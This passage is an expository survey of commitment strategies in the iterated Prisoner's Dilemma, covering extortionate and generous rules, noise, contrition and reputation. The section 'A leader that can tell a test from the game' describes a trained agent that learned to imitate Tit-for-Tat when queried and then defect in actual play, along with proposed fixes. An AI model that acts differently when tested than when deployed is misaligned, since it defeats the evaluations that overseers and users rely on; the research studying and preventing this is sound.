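| C, C | 2 − 6 = −4 | 22/26 |
| C, D | −1 − 12 = −13 | 13/26 |
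| D, C | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| D, D | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

The middle column measures how far each outcome is from the intended three-to-one division. The leader's chance of changing its move is this number, ignoring the sign, divided by 26. After mutual cooperation, for instance, the leader switches to defection with probability 4/26.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives an elementary proof that this works. The leader cannot change from cooperating to defecting twice without changing back in between, so over a long game the two kinds of change are equally frequent. Changes to defecting happen after CC and CD, where the middle column is negative, and changes to cooperating happen after DC, where it is positive. The chance of each change is proportional to the size of the number in the column, so the negative and positive numbers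 cancel over the game, and the leader's average surplus is exactly three times the follower's.

The follower controls only the size of the two surpluses. Both are zero if it always defects. If it always cooperates, the leader cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds, and the follower averages 21/11 (about 1.91) while the leader averages 41/11 (about 3.73). Since the follower can raise its own payoff only by raising the leader's by three times as much, always cooperating is its best reply. Press and Dyson also prove that the follower gains nothing by remembering more of the game than the leader does, or by changing its strategy quickly.

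For an extortion factor χ, the best payoffs are (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) for the leader and (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ) for the follower:

| Extortion factor | Leader | Follower | Cooperation the leader returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Tit-for-Tat) | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 64% |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 53% |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 44% |
| Limit | 4.33 | 1 | 33% |

The limit is the solution of the linear program. Tit-for-Tat is at the other end of the same family, since setting the factor to 1 and choosing the remaining free parameter suitably gives exactly its four probabilities.

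*Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) reports that some economists were unimpressed by these strategies because the folk theorem already allowed for such unequal divisions. That objection is fair as a statement about what a leader can earn from a best-responding follower. But Press and Dyson also showed that the three-to-one division holds whatever the follower's motives. Even a spiteful follower can only shrink both surpluses, without changing their ratio.

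### Partners and generous strategies

In the same paper, Hilbe and colleagues define a contrasting class, *partner strategies*. A partner strategy is never the first to defect, and if its user earns less than 3 a round, the other player does too. A follower that maximizes its own payoff therefore gives the leader 3 a round. Tit-for-Tat is a partner strategy when δ is above 2/3, and grim trigger is one when δ is above 1/2, the same thresholds as before. If grim trigger is not a partner strategy at a given δ, no memory-one strategy is.

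*Generous* strategies are partner strategies that enforce their own linear relation between the two players' payoffs. When payoffs fall short of 3, the player using the generous strategy has the larger shortfall. The follower still does best by always cooperating, because its shortfall shrinks along with the leader's. A generous leader and a Tit-for-Tat leader therefore both get 3 against a best-responding follower, and generosity lowers the leader's payoff only if the follower does not respond this way.

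A generous leader and an extortionate one can differ only in their first move. At δ = 0.8, Hilbe and colleagues give an example of each in which the leader cooperates with probability 1 after mutual cooperation, 0.125 after only the leader cooperated, 0.75 after only the follower cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. The generous leader opens by cooperating and the extortionate leader by defecting. If the follower always cooperates, the generous leader and the follower each get 3, while the extortionate leader gets a discounted average of 3.5 and leaves the follower 2.25. The extortionate leader gains its entire advantage before it first cooperates, because it never defects against this follower after that.

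Wang and Lin (2020), in *Nice Invincible Strategy for the Average-Payoff IPD*, call a strategy *invincible* if its long-run average payoff is never below its opponent's. They prove that Tit-for-Tat and all extortionate strategies are invincible. Tit-for-Tat can fall behind by only one round, which doesn't affect an average over infinitely many rounds. That round does matter when future payoffs are discounted. Hilbe and colleagues show that no linear strategy can then enforce exactly equal payoffs, and that a memory-one player who wants never to fall behind must defect in the first round.

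Extortionate and generous strategies usually involve chance, so a follower that saw each of the leader's moves before choosing its own would have extra information. Press and Dyson's equation would still hold, because the argument from the leader's changes of move does not depend on what the follower sees. LaPorte, Pracher and Pal (2026), in *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity*, similarly found that six major classes of symmetric memory-one equilibria in two-action games survive when one player has to reveal each move first.

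### Reasons to choose Tit-for-Tat anyway

One reason to prefer Tit-for-Tat is that it divides the gains equally. A purely selfish leader doesn't care about this, and would get 4/3 of a point less per round by using Tit-for-Tat. But a leader prefers full cooperation if it values the follower's points at more than two thirds of its own, because each round of exploitation that replaces mutual cooperation gives the leader 2 more points and the follower 3 fewer. Tit-for-Tat also produces more points in total, 6 per round against 16/3 at the selfish optimum. Two selfish players who didn't yet know which of them would lead would both prefer a rule requiring Tit-for-Tat, since each would expect 3 points per round with the rule and 8/3 without it.

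Under Tit-for-Tat, a patient follower also earns about 2 points a round more by obeying than by refusing. With an extortion factor of 3, the difference is 0.91. At the selfish optimum it is zero, so any small motive the model leaves out, such as resentment, doubt about the leader's commitment or a slightly better alternative elsewhere, could tip the follower into refusing. Suppose Tit-for-Tat is certain to earn the leader 3 points a round, and a follower who rejects a harsher rule defects for good, which leaves the leader with 1. The selfish optimum is then the better choice only if the probability that the follower accepts it is above 60%. For an extortion factor of 3, the threshold is 73%, though more followers would presumably accept.

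People sometimes resist extortion, although *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity in long games against people who knew their opponent was a computer. Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A follower that believes the leader might relent has a reason to hold out for a lower factor. If the leader is committed, the follower only loses points by holding out.

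The margin matters more when the leader knows little about the follower. Collina and colleagues' method requires the follower's whole payoff table, and they construct a game in which a leader who has to learn those payoffs can secure little more than half of what an informed leader gets. A leader using Tit-for-Tat doesn't need the table, because the strategy works in any Prisoner's Dilemma if the follower is patient enough. A leader who overestimates the follower's patience also loses less with Tit-for-Tat than with a permanent threat. If the follower alternates between cooperating and defecting, the leader still gets 2.5 a round, whereas the same mistake with a permanent threat leads to permanent defection.

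This is a good argument against pressing the follower to its limit, but a weaker one for stopping exactly at equality. A leader that reduces the follower's payoff from 3 to 2.9 raises its own from 3 to 3.07. If the follower is certain to accept equal payoffs, the reduction is worthwhile unless it raises the risk of refusal by more than about 3 percentage points. Such a small change would raise the risk that much only if equality were special to the follower, as it might be if the follower cares about fairness.

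A follower that can leave the game creates a different difficulty. In *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*, Kangas (2026) lets either player end the relationship after any round and asks which linear relations a player can still enforce against every possible opponent. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player cannot enforce any relation that involves only the two total payoffs. The leader relies on later rounds to correct an imbalance, and the follower can leave before then. A leader therefore cannot guarantee extortion or Tit-for-Tat's equal division, since a follower facing Tit-for-Tat can defect once, collect 5 against 0 and leave. But the result also covers opponents that gain nothing by leaving. In Kangas's model, leaving yields a payoff of zero and no payoff in the game is negative, so a follower interested only in its own total would have no reason to leave an extortionate leader.

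The remaining reason against extortion applies when a leader might face another committed player instead of a follower. Two Tit-for-Tat players cooperate throughout and get 3 each, while two extortioners get 1 each, because they cannot both have the larger surplus and no other payoffs satisfy both of their equations. This counts against extortion only to the extent that the other committed players use Tit-for-Tat or something equally cooperative. Tit-for-Tat also ends up with 1 against an extortioner, so a leader in a world of extortioners would lose nothing by joining them.

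Much of the evidence for this last reason comes from simulated evolution, where successful strategies spread and increasingly meet copies of themselves. Hilbe and colleagues (2012) found that extortioners never became the most common type in a large population, although they helped cooperation get started by displacing defectors. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, reached a similar conclusion about extortion with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies can replace any non-cooperative zero-determinant strategy in all but the smallest populations. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, Tit-for-Tat also helped cooperation get started, but the strategy that eventually took over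 was *win-stay, lose-shift*, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round.

A leader facing a follower, however, never meets its own kind. Hilbe and colleagues modelled a situation closer to this, in which hosts and the symbionts that live in them are separate populations evolving at different speeds. When the symbionts adapted faster, the hosts evolved to extort them, and in one set of simulations the hosts took more than 90% of the surplus. The slower population was in effect the leader, because its slow evolution committed it to its strategy while the other population adapted.

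The extortioner's success depended on being slow to change its rule. Once the followers always cooperate, an extortioner has an incentive to drop its rule and defect in every round. A Tit-for-Tat leader has a stronger incentive, because it would gain 2 points a round at first, compared with 1.27 for an extortioner with a factor of 3 and 0.67 for a leader at the selfish optimum. A leader that concedes more to its follower therefore needs a more binding commitment.

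## How much error and forgiveness the commitment can bear

We have assumed so far that both players make the moves they intend and see each other's moves correctly. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that Tit-for-Tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of such errors, or noise. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, count its inability to correct mistakes as one of its two weaknesses. These problems arise when both players use Tit-for-Tat, but a follower who best-responds to a Tit-for-Tat leader does not use it.

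### When both players retaliate

Suppose both players use Tit-for-Tat, and each move has a small probability e of being reversed. A slip during mutual cooperation makes the players take turns defecting, for an average payoff of 2.5 each per round, until somebody slips again. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, mutual cooperation returns. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both players defect until another slip restarts the alternation.

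The two ways out of alternation are equally likely, so in the long run the players spend half their time alternating, a quarter in mutual cooperation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each averages

(5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25,

which is what they would get by tossing coins. The error rate does not appear in the answer because rarer errors slow down every change equally, including the recoveries.

The error rate affects how long the decline takes. With 1% errors, mutual cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average before a slip ends it. If δ is 0.9, the players' discounted average payoff is still 2.90, but at the δ of Axelrod's second tournament, about 0.997, it is about 2.4. The collapse is therefore a bigger problem for long relationships than for short ones.

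Retaliation also hurts cooperation between people. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that noise reduced cooperation when a partner followed strict Tit-for-Tat.

### When the follower best-responds

A patient follower cooperates whatever its standing, so it can ignore a slip by the leader. It gets 0 instead of 3 in that round and cooperates again in the next. The leader copies its cooperation, and mutual cooperation resumes.

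*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) proves a general version of this for games without discounting. If a leader responds only to the follower's last n moves, the follower always has a best reply that depends only on those same n moves, so it doesn't need to observe the leader's moves.

If the follower defects by mistake, the leader defects in the next round. The follower gets 5 and then 0, while the leader gets 0 and then 5, so each gets 5 points over the two rounds instead of 6. If both players make errors 1% of the time, the leader averages 3.01 per round in the long run and the follower 2.96, compared with 2.25 each for two Tit-for-Tat players.

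*Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) notes that Tit-for-Tat generally stops enforcing equal payoffs once there are observation errors. For example, if 10% of the leader's responses are wrong and the follower makes no mistakes, the leader averages 3.2 and the follower 2.7. The leader comes out slightly ahead because each mistaken defection gives it 5 and reduces the follower's payoff from 3 to 0.

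### How much noise deterrence survives

All this assumes that the follower still finds cooperation worthwhile when the leader's responses are unreliable. Let the leader cooperate with probability p after the follower cooperates and with probability q after the follower defects. If the leader cooperates with probability x in a given round, the follower gains 1 + x in that round by defecting rather than cooperating, as in the single-round game.

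Now suppose the follower will cooperate from the next round on. Its present move then affects only the leader's next one. By cooperating now, it makes the leader cooperate next time with probability p instead of q, which is worth 3(p − q), or 3δ(p − q) after discounting. A follower in good standing has x = p, so it cooperates if

3δ(p − q) ≥ 1 + p.

In bad standing the immediate gain is only 1 + q, so the condition is easier to meet whenever p is larger than q. If the inequality holds, no single departure from always cooperating raises the overall payoff in either standing. With discounting, this is enough to make always cooperating a best reply. Setting p = 1 and q = 0 gives the error-free threshold of 2/3.

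*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives a simpler version of this condition for games in which cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Without discounting, cooperating more raises a player's payoff when the other player's p − q exceeds c/b. With the payoffs used here, the condition has an extra p on the right because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

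The condition determines how much of each kind of unreliability a follower will tolerate. In the first two columns below, the leader has only the fault named. In the last column, the leader plays Tit-for-Tat but mistakenly reverses either response with the same probability.

| Follower's δ | Most often the leader can forgive a defection | Most often it can fail to return cooperation | Highest rate of reversed responses |
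|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5% | 9% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 29% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 41% | 16% |
| Limit as δ approaches 1 | 33% | 50% | 20% |

If responses are reversed with probability e, then p = 1 − e and q = e, and the limit on e is (3δ − 2)/(6δ − 1). At δ = 0.9 this is 0.7/4.4, or about 0.16. The follower's own slips do not lower this limit. If both players slip at the same rate, it rises to about 0.18, because a follower that sometimes defects by accident gains a little more from the leader's cooperation.

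Unearned forgiveness weakens deterrence more than unearned punishment does. Both narrow the gap between p and q, but a leader who often fails to return cooperation also makes defection less profitable, because the leader is less likely to be cooperating when the follower defects. A selfish leader could exploit this through a crude form of extortion, deliberately withholding cooperation and passing it off as error. At δ = 0.9 it could do this 41% of the time and average 3.82.

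A leader that forgives too much gives the follower a reason to defect. If it forgives 30% of defections at δ = 0.9, the follower's best reply is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which lowers the leader's average payoff from 3 to 2.2. If the leader forgives more than about 57%, the follower defects in every round.

### Mistaken moves and mistaken observations

A leader playing Tit-for-Tat can make an error of execution, playing a move it did not intend, or an error of perception, misreading the follower's last move and perhaps punishing a defection that never happened. Both have the same effect on the follower, because in either case the leader defects after cooperation or cooperates after defection. If the leader misreads 5% of moves and misplays 5% of its own, its responses are reversed 9.5% of the time, because two errors in the same round cancel out. This rate is well below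 the 16% limit.

The distinction matters more when the players try to repair mistakes. Both can agree on who defected after an error of execution, but not after an error of perception, when each may think the other defected first.

### Generous Tit-for-Tat

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity, which he showed can be done without inviting exploitation. Generous Tit-for-Tat always returns cooperation but sometimes forgives a defection. Glynatsi and colleagues give the most it can forgive without discounting as

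min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)},

which is min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3 here. The first number keeps alternation from paying and the second does the same for permanent defection. It is also the limit of the condition above as δ approaches 1, and Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, use 1/3 as the standard version of the strategy.

Against a follower that always cooperates, generosity has nothing to repair. It costs the leader a little, because the leader sometimes returns 3 points' worth of cooperation after a follower's slip when it could have collected 5 by punishing. Its value lies in insuring against a follower that retaliates. The formula for two reactive strategies in *Direct Reciprocity* gives these long-run averages for the leader when both players make 1% errors:

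| Leader's rule | Follower always cooperates | Follower plays Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 3.009 | 2.25 |
| Tit-for-Tat, forgiving 20% of defections | 3.006 | 2.89 |

Forgiving 20% of defections lowers the leader's score by about 0.004 points a round but raises it by 0.64 when the follower retaliates, so it is worthwhile even if only 1% of followers retaliate. It also leaves deterrence intact at δ = 0.9. Forgiving 25% would be slightly too much, because the 1% error rate also weakens deterrence.

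A leader should therefore keep its forgiveness some way below the maximum. In Wolfe and Plotkin's game, a player exactly at the limit gives the other player the same payoff whatever the other does, so the other has no reason to cooperate. In their simulations of populations where everyone adjusts their strategy at the same rate, a small increase in forgiveness beyond the limit eventually led to universal defection. A committed leader would not drift this way, but it could still exceed the limit if it slightly misjudged the payoffs or the follower's patience.

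A longer memory doesn't reduce how much a leader must punish an isolated defection. A follower that does not discount gains 2 points from the defection and loses 3 each time the leader withholds cooperation in response, so the leader has to withhold at least two thirds of a round's cooperation on average. A leader that remembers two rounds can spread this over both, with a one-third chance of punishment in each. Tit-for-Two-Tats defects only after two defections in a row, so a follower can alternate between defecting and cooperating without being punished, and average 4 points a round.

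### Contrite Tit-for-Tat

Robert Sugden proposed a different repair, contrite Tit-for-Tat, in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986). A player who defects without provocation loses its good standing and accepts one round of punishment, while the player who punishes it stays in good standing. Standing therefore depends on whether a defection was justified, not just on the last move. A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and the other player is not.

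Suppose a contrite leader defects by mistake against a Tit-for-Tat follower. The follower defects in the next round while the leader cooperates. An ordinary Tit-for-Tat leader would then retaliate, but the contrite leader treats the follower's defection as deserved and cooperates, which ends the quarrel. If the follower defects by mistake instead, the leader punishes it, the follower copies the punishment, and the leader treats that defection as unprovoked and punishes again. To end this kind of quarrel, the follower must be contrite too.

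Contrition does not weaken deterrence, since the leader still punishes every unprovoked defection it sees, and the follower's threshold remains 2/3. But the leader no longer gains from its own slips. A follower that understands the rule will defect once after each slip, knowing that the leader won't respond, so the leader gets 5 and then 0 instead of 5 and then 3.

Boerlijst and colleagues show that contrite tit-for-tat fails when players misread moves. If one player wrongly believes that the other has defected, it defects in return and considers this justified. The other sees an unprovoked defection and punishes it, and the two then take turns defecting, each averaging 2.5 points per round.

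Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generosity and contrition in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using tournaments, simulated evolution and theory. When players sometimes made moves they didn't intend, generosity was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, and contrition was even more effective against players who had. A leader's choice between the two similarly depends on whether the follower is likely to retaliate blindly or to recognise an apology.

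### Win-stay, lose-shift

Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, reported that the rule in their title, which they called Pavlov, was unexpectedly successful in simulated evolution. A player using it stays with its move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and shifts to the other move after a payoff of 1 or 0. When two such players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then both cooperate again. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the players recover just as quickly from a misread move.

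As a commitment, though, win-stay, lose-shift is a poor choice with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A follower that always defects gets 5, then 1, then 5 again, because the leader returns to cooperation after each round of mutual defection. This averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, but the higher payoff comes first, so any impatient follower prefers always defecting. At δ = 0.9 the follower gains only about 1 point over the whole game, 31.1 instead of 30, while the leader's average falls from 3 to 0.5. According to Boerlijst and colleagues, the strategy generally resists such deviations when T + δP < R + δR, which here would require δ above 1.

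A more cautious version, Prudent Pavlov, resumes cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. Two players using it recover from both kinds of error, and it deters deliberate defection when δ is above about 0.62, a slightly lower threshold than Tit-for-Tat's. Recovering from each mistake takes two rounds of mutual defection, so the follower has to defect too. If the follower keeps cooperating after the leader defects by mistake, the leader keeps exploiting it.

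## Whether the follower can know and trust the commitment

A leader's rule influences the follower only if the follower knows the rule and expects the leader to keep it. If the leader is bound to Tit-for-Tat but the follower doesn't know it, the commitment has no effect until the follower discovers it through play. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) holds that a player whose policy the follower cannot observe is not a leader. Even a follower who sees that the leader is using Tit-for-Tat now may suspect that the leader will stop.

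### Announcing, demonstrating, publishing and binding

A leader loses no payoff by announcing Tit-for-Tat, so a selfish player who plans to defect would announce it too, because it would also like the follower to expect Tit-for-Tat. The announcement is useful only if something else binds the leader, in which case the follower doesn't have to discover the rule for itself.

Play is better evidence, but incomplete. As with grim trigger, the follower learns how the leader responds to a defection only by defecting. The follower also can't tell from past play what the leader will do later. A player who intends to defect in the last round looks the same as a Tit-for-Tat player until then.

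If the leader's rule is a computer program, the leader can let the follower examine it. Gerstgrasser and Parkes distinguish between reading a program's parameters and querying it, which means presenting it with a situation and recording its move. If the leader responds only to the follower's last move, three queries are enough, one for the first round, one for the move after cooperation and one for the move after defection. If the rule depends on the follower's last ten moves, the follower needs 2,047 queries, and if the rule involves chance, the follower has to repeat each query many times. Reading the program avoids these queries, although the follower may still find it hard to compute a best reply.

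Publishing a program binds the leader only if that program is the one that plays and the leader can't replace it. Garrido-Merchán describes frozen weights, the fixed parameters of a trained neural network, as machine learning's counterpart to a credible commitment.

The follower does not need to be certain that the leader is bound to Tit-for-Tat. Suppose the leader has some chance in every round of abandoning it and defecting from then on. At δ = 0.9, the follower's best plan is still to cooperate until that happens, provided the chance is below about 18% per round. The follower can tolerate this much doubt because it loses only one point when the leader betrays it, getting 0 instead of 1 in that round, and then defects too.

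### Why a leader might break its rule

A follower that trusts the leader completely can cooperate whatever the leader does, since that is a best reply to Tit-for-Tat. But this gives a leader that isn't bound to the rule a strong reason to cheat. At δ = 0.9, defecting against such a follower in every round earns the leader 50, while keeping to the rule earns it 30.

The follower can remove this temptation by playing Tit-for-Tat itself, which is also a best reply as long as nobody makes mistakes. A leader that defected in every round would then get only 14. If mistakes do happen, this precaution lowers the follower's payoff considerably, because each mistake sets off a run of retaliation.

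Whether the leader is tempted to skip a punishment depends on what it expects the follower to do next. If the follower accepts the punishment and cooperates, punishing earns the leader 2 points more than overlooking the defection. But if the follower answers with another defection, punishing starts the endless alternation, and a patient leader not bound by a commitment would rather forgive.

A follower can exploit a leader's ability to forgive by threatening to retaliate against any punishment. If the leader always gives in, the follower can defect in every round and collect 5 each time while the leader gets 0. The threat doesn't work against a leader that cannot forgive. Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Stackelberg POMDP* that subgame perfection excludes commitments to actions a leader would later want to revise, which may lower the leader's payoff.

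Grim trigger works on less patient followers than Tit-for-Tat does, but an unbound leader would find its threat harder to make believable. After one defection, both players would gain by cancelling the permanent punishment and starting again, so a follower that foresees this has no reason to fear the punishment. Under Tit-for-Tat, a leader whose follower is ready to accept punishment would lose 2 points by cancelling it.

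### A small chance of being bound

A leader that is not bound may still benefit if the follower thinks it might be. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed this for a game with a known number of rounds and no discounting, where two players known to be rational and unbound would defect throughout. They assumed that the follower assigns a small probability ε to the possibility that the other player can only play Tit-for-Tat. (They call this probability δ, which here remains the discount factor.)

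If the other player is unbound and ever departs from Tit-for-Tat, the follower learns that this player is unbound, and both defect for the rest of the game. The unbound player can gain at most 4 points over mutual defection by departing, since it can get 5 instead of 1 in that round and gets 1 in every later round.

A leader that isn't bound to Tit-for-Tat can still gain by imitating it. With n rounds left and both players cooperating so far, the follower can continue to cooperate until the leader defects, and then defect permanently. Compared with mutual defection, this earns the follower 2 extra points a round if the leader is bound, and loses it at most 1 point if not. If the leader is bound with probability ε, the follower can therefore expect at least 2εn − 1 points more than from mutual defection, and in equilibrium it must do at least this well. A player using Tit-for-Tat never finishes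 more than 5 points behind its opponent, so the imitator's gain also grows with the number of rounds left.

When enough rounds remain, this gain exceeds the 4 points from defecting. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the proof shows that more than 2 + 6/ε remaining rounds are enough. While that many rounds remain, the unbound player behaves exactly like the bound one, so the follower learns nothing about which one it faces.

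Kreps and colleagues also bound the number of rounds in which anyone defects, and the bound does not depend on the length of the game. If we exclude equilibria that could be improved for one player without hurting the other, all defection falls within the last 3 + 6/ε rounds, which is 63 rounds when ε is 10% and 603 when it is 1%. In a game of 1,000 rounds, even a 1% chance therefore guarantees nearly 400 rounds of cooperation. They describe their bounds as loose, so cooperation may last much longer.

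Cooperation can continue even when the follower knows that the other player is unbound, if the other player isn't sure that the follower knows. The other player then keeps imitating Tit-for-Tat in the hope of deceiving the follower, and the follower acts as if deceived because it benefits too. Kreps and colleagues show that this can continue through further layers of uncertainty. Cooperation would break down if it were *common knowledge* that the player is unbound, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

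A small chance that a player is bound to a rule of response supports cooperation better than a small chance that it enjoys returning cooperation. Suppose the follower thinks the other player might enjoy returning cooperation, but is certain that it isn't bound to any rule. If only the follower has this doubt, both players still defect throughout. If each has it about the other, cooperation until near the end becomes an equilibrium, but long-run cooperation may also fail to develop.

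Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993). They controlled whether subjects could build reputations and manipulated subjects' beliefs about whether the opponent was irrational or altruistic. The responses strongly supported the model. However, the model doesn't explain why anybody would suspect the other player of being bound to Tit-for-Tat. Guttman addresses this in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* with an evolutionary model that includes both rational players and Tit-for-Tat players, so uncertainty about the opponent arises within the model.

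### Followers who play only once

Many leaders deal with a series of people, each of whom has heard how the leader treated the earlier ones. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) studies a player who stays for the whole game and faces opponents who each play once, after observing all earlier play. Suppose the opponents assign even a small positive probability to the long-lived player always making the move it would most like to commit to. If that player is patient enough, it gets nearly its single-round Stackelberg value, or more, in every Nash equilibrium.

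In the restaurant example, suppose the leader dines with a different friend each night, and the friends initially think there is a 1% chance that the leader always goes to its own favourite restaurant. A friend gets 1 for joining the leader there and 2 for meeting it at her own favourite, so she will join the leader only if she thinks the chance of finding it there is more than two-thirds. If she stays away, she must have thought the chance was at most two-thirds, so when the leader goes there anyway, later friends raise their estimate that it always does so by a factor of at least 1.5. This can happen on at most 11 nights before the estimate passes two-thirds and everyone joins the leader, so a patient leader loses little by dining alone on those nights.

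In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same theorem guarantees the leader very little, because the single-round Stackelberg value is 1, which the leader could get by always defecting. A reputation for Tit-for-Tat doesn't help because each opponent leaves before the leader can respond.

The difficulty is that the followers stay only briefly. A follower who stays longer has a reason to care about how the leader will respond, so the relevant benchmark becomes the Stackelberg value of the repeated game. In *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996) studied a patient player facing a less patient opponent who still cares about the future, when each sees only an imperfect signal of the other's moves. They found that the patient player gets almost the largest payoff consistent with the opponent best-responding in a finitely repeated version of the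 game.

*Competition, Reputation, and Market Power* summarises the general result that a sufficiently patient player facing a single long-lived opponent can guarantee itself close to the most it could get while leaving the opponent its threat value. It also finds that facing several long-lived opponents can severely restrict this power.

With the payoffs used here, that maximum is 13/3, not 3. Reputation therefore gives a patient leader no particular reason to imitate Tit-for-Tat. Kreps and colleagues obtain mutual cooperation because their follower thinks Tit-for-Tat is the only rule the other player might be bound to. If the follower also suspects that the leader may be bound to an extortionate rule, a patient leader would prefer a reputation for extortion.

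### A leader that can tell a test from the game

A follower that tests the leader's rule before play assumes that the leader will respond the same way in the game. Gerstgrasser and Parkes trained a leader that violated this assumption. At the start of each training episode, the follower queried the leader's response to every possible situation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with one round of memory, then played its learned best reply. The researchers added one binary signal to the leader's input, set to 0 during the queries and 1 during the game. The leader learned to induce cooperation by answering the queries as Tit-for-Tat would, and then to defect throughout the game.

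Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with five-round games. They first trained followers against all eight leader rules that consist of a fixed first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. They checked that each trained follower came close to the best reply possible with one round of memory. Then they trained leaders against these followers, with and without the signal, in 25 independent runs per setting.

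The experiment used payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, or 3, 2, 1 and 0 after adding 3 to each. On the second scale, every leader with the signal averaged 3 a round, the maximum, because it defected in all five rounds while the follower cooperated. Every leader without the signal averaged 2.2, which is the average from defecting once against a cooperating follower and then cooperating with it for four rounds. A leader that opened with defection and then copied the follower would make these moves. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same moves would average 5 with the signal and 3.4 without it.

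The follower responded to Tit-for-Tat, but the deceptive leader always defected, so the leader's 3 points are not a Stackelberg payoff. A follower that knew the leader's real strategy would have defected too, leaving the leader with 1 point.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes call the missing condition *leader invariance*, meaning the leader must act the same way during queries as in the game. The 2026 paper imposes it by letting the leader's choice depend only on what has happened in the game, real or hypothetical, and not on earlier queries or the current phase. The leader can still remember previous rounds of the game. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that every possible commitment corresponds to a policy of this kind with the same expected payoff, so the restriction rules out deception but still allows every genuine commitment.

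Removing the explicit signal may not be enough in practice. Gerstgrasser and Parkes point out that a neural network could learn to distinguish the two phases from a step counter, and that a network with memory could easily keep its own count. They suggest clearing the leader's memory between queries, or penalising it during training for behaving differently in the two phases.

The leader gained more from the deception because the follower did not adapt to it. The follower had trained only against leaders that answered queries truthfully, so it had never needed to respond to a broken promise, and it cooperated in all five rounds. A follower that stopped cooperating after the leader's first unprovoked defection would have lost only one round. So a follower that tests a rule in advance still needs to watch whether the leader keeps to it.

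### Moving first in each round

Some research uses "leader" for a player who moves first in each round, where the other player sees that move before choosing its own. Moving first is different from being committed to a rule. A player who merely moves first in a single round gains nothing, and in the copying game the committed player moved second.

LaPorte and colleagues ask what happens to an equilibrium of the ordinary repeated game when one player starts to see the other's moves in advance. They call a pair of strategies *leader–follower stable* if neither player could gain by switching to any other strategy, including one that responds to the other player's move in the current round.

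If the strategies remember only one round, four alternatives are enough to test this: always cooperate, always defect, copy the other player's current move, or do the opposite. As in the two-state argument for Tit-for-Tat, nothing earlier matters once the follower sees the leader's current move, because the leader's next move depends only on the outcome of this round. The follower therefore only has to choose one response to cooperation and one to defection, which gives four combinations. Checking for an ordinary Nash equilibrium among such strategies involves 32 alternatives.

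Against Tit-for-Tat, a follower who copies the leader's moves or always cooperates gets unbroken cooperation. A follower who does the opposite of the leader produces alternation, defecting when the leader cooperates and cooperating when the leader defects. The test therefore gives the usual thresholds of 1/2 for permanent defection and 2/3 for alternation. Seeing the leader's moves in advance doesn't help the follower, because Tit-for-Tat is already fully predictable.

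The result is more surprising for generous Tit-for-Tat, because a follower that has defected could see whether the leader is about to forgive it. Under LaPorte and colleagues' conditions, the limit on forgiveness is the same as in the ordinary game, about 26% at δ = 0.9, so a leader using this rule doesn't need to hide its next move.

Stability can fail when strategies have longer memories. LaPorte and colleagues give an example from the Snowdrift game, in which each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 2.5. Their strategy cooperates if nobody has defected in the last two rounds, and otherwise cooperates with a probability of about 3/7. After a defection, an opponent that can't see the strategy's next move expects about 2.71 a round whatever it does, so a patient player doesn't gain by defecting. An opponent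 that can see each move in advance can defect when the strategy cooperates, getting 5, and cooperate when it defects, getting 2.5. One player then defects in every round, so the punishment never ends, and the opponent averages 3.57 a round, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

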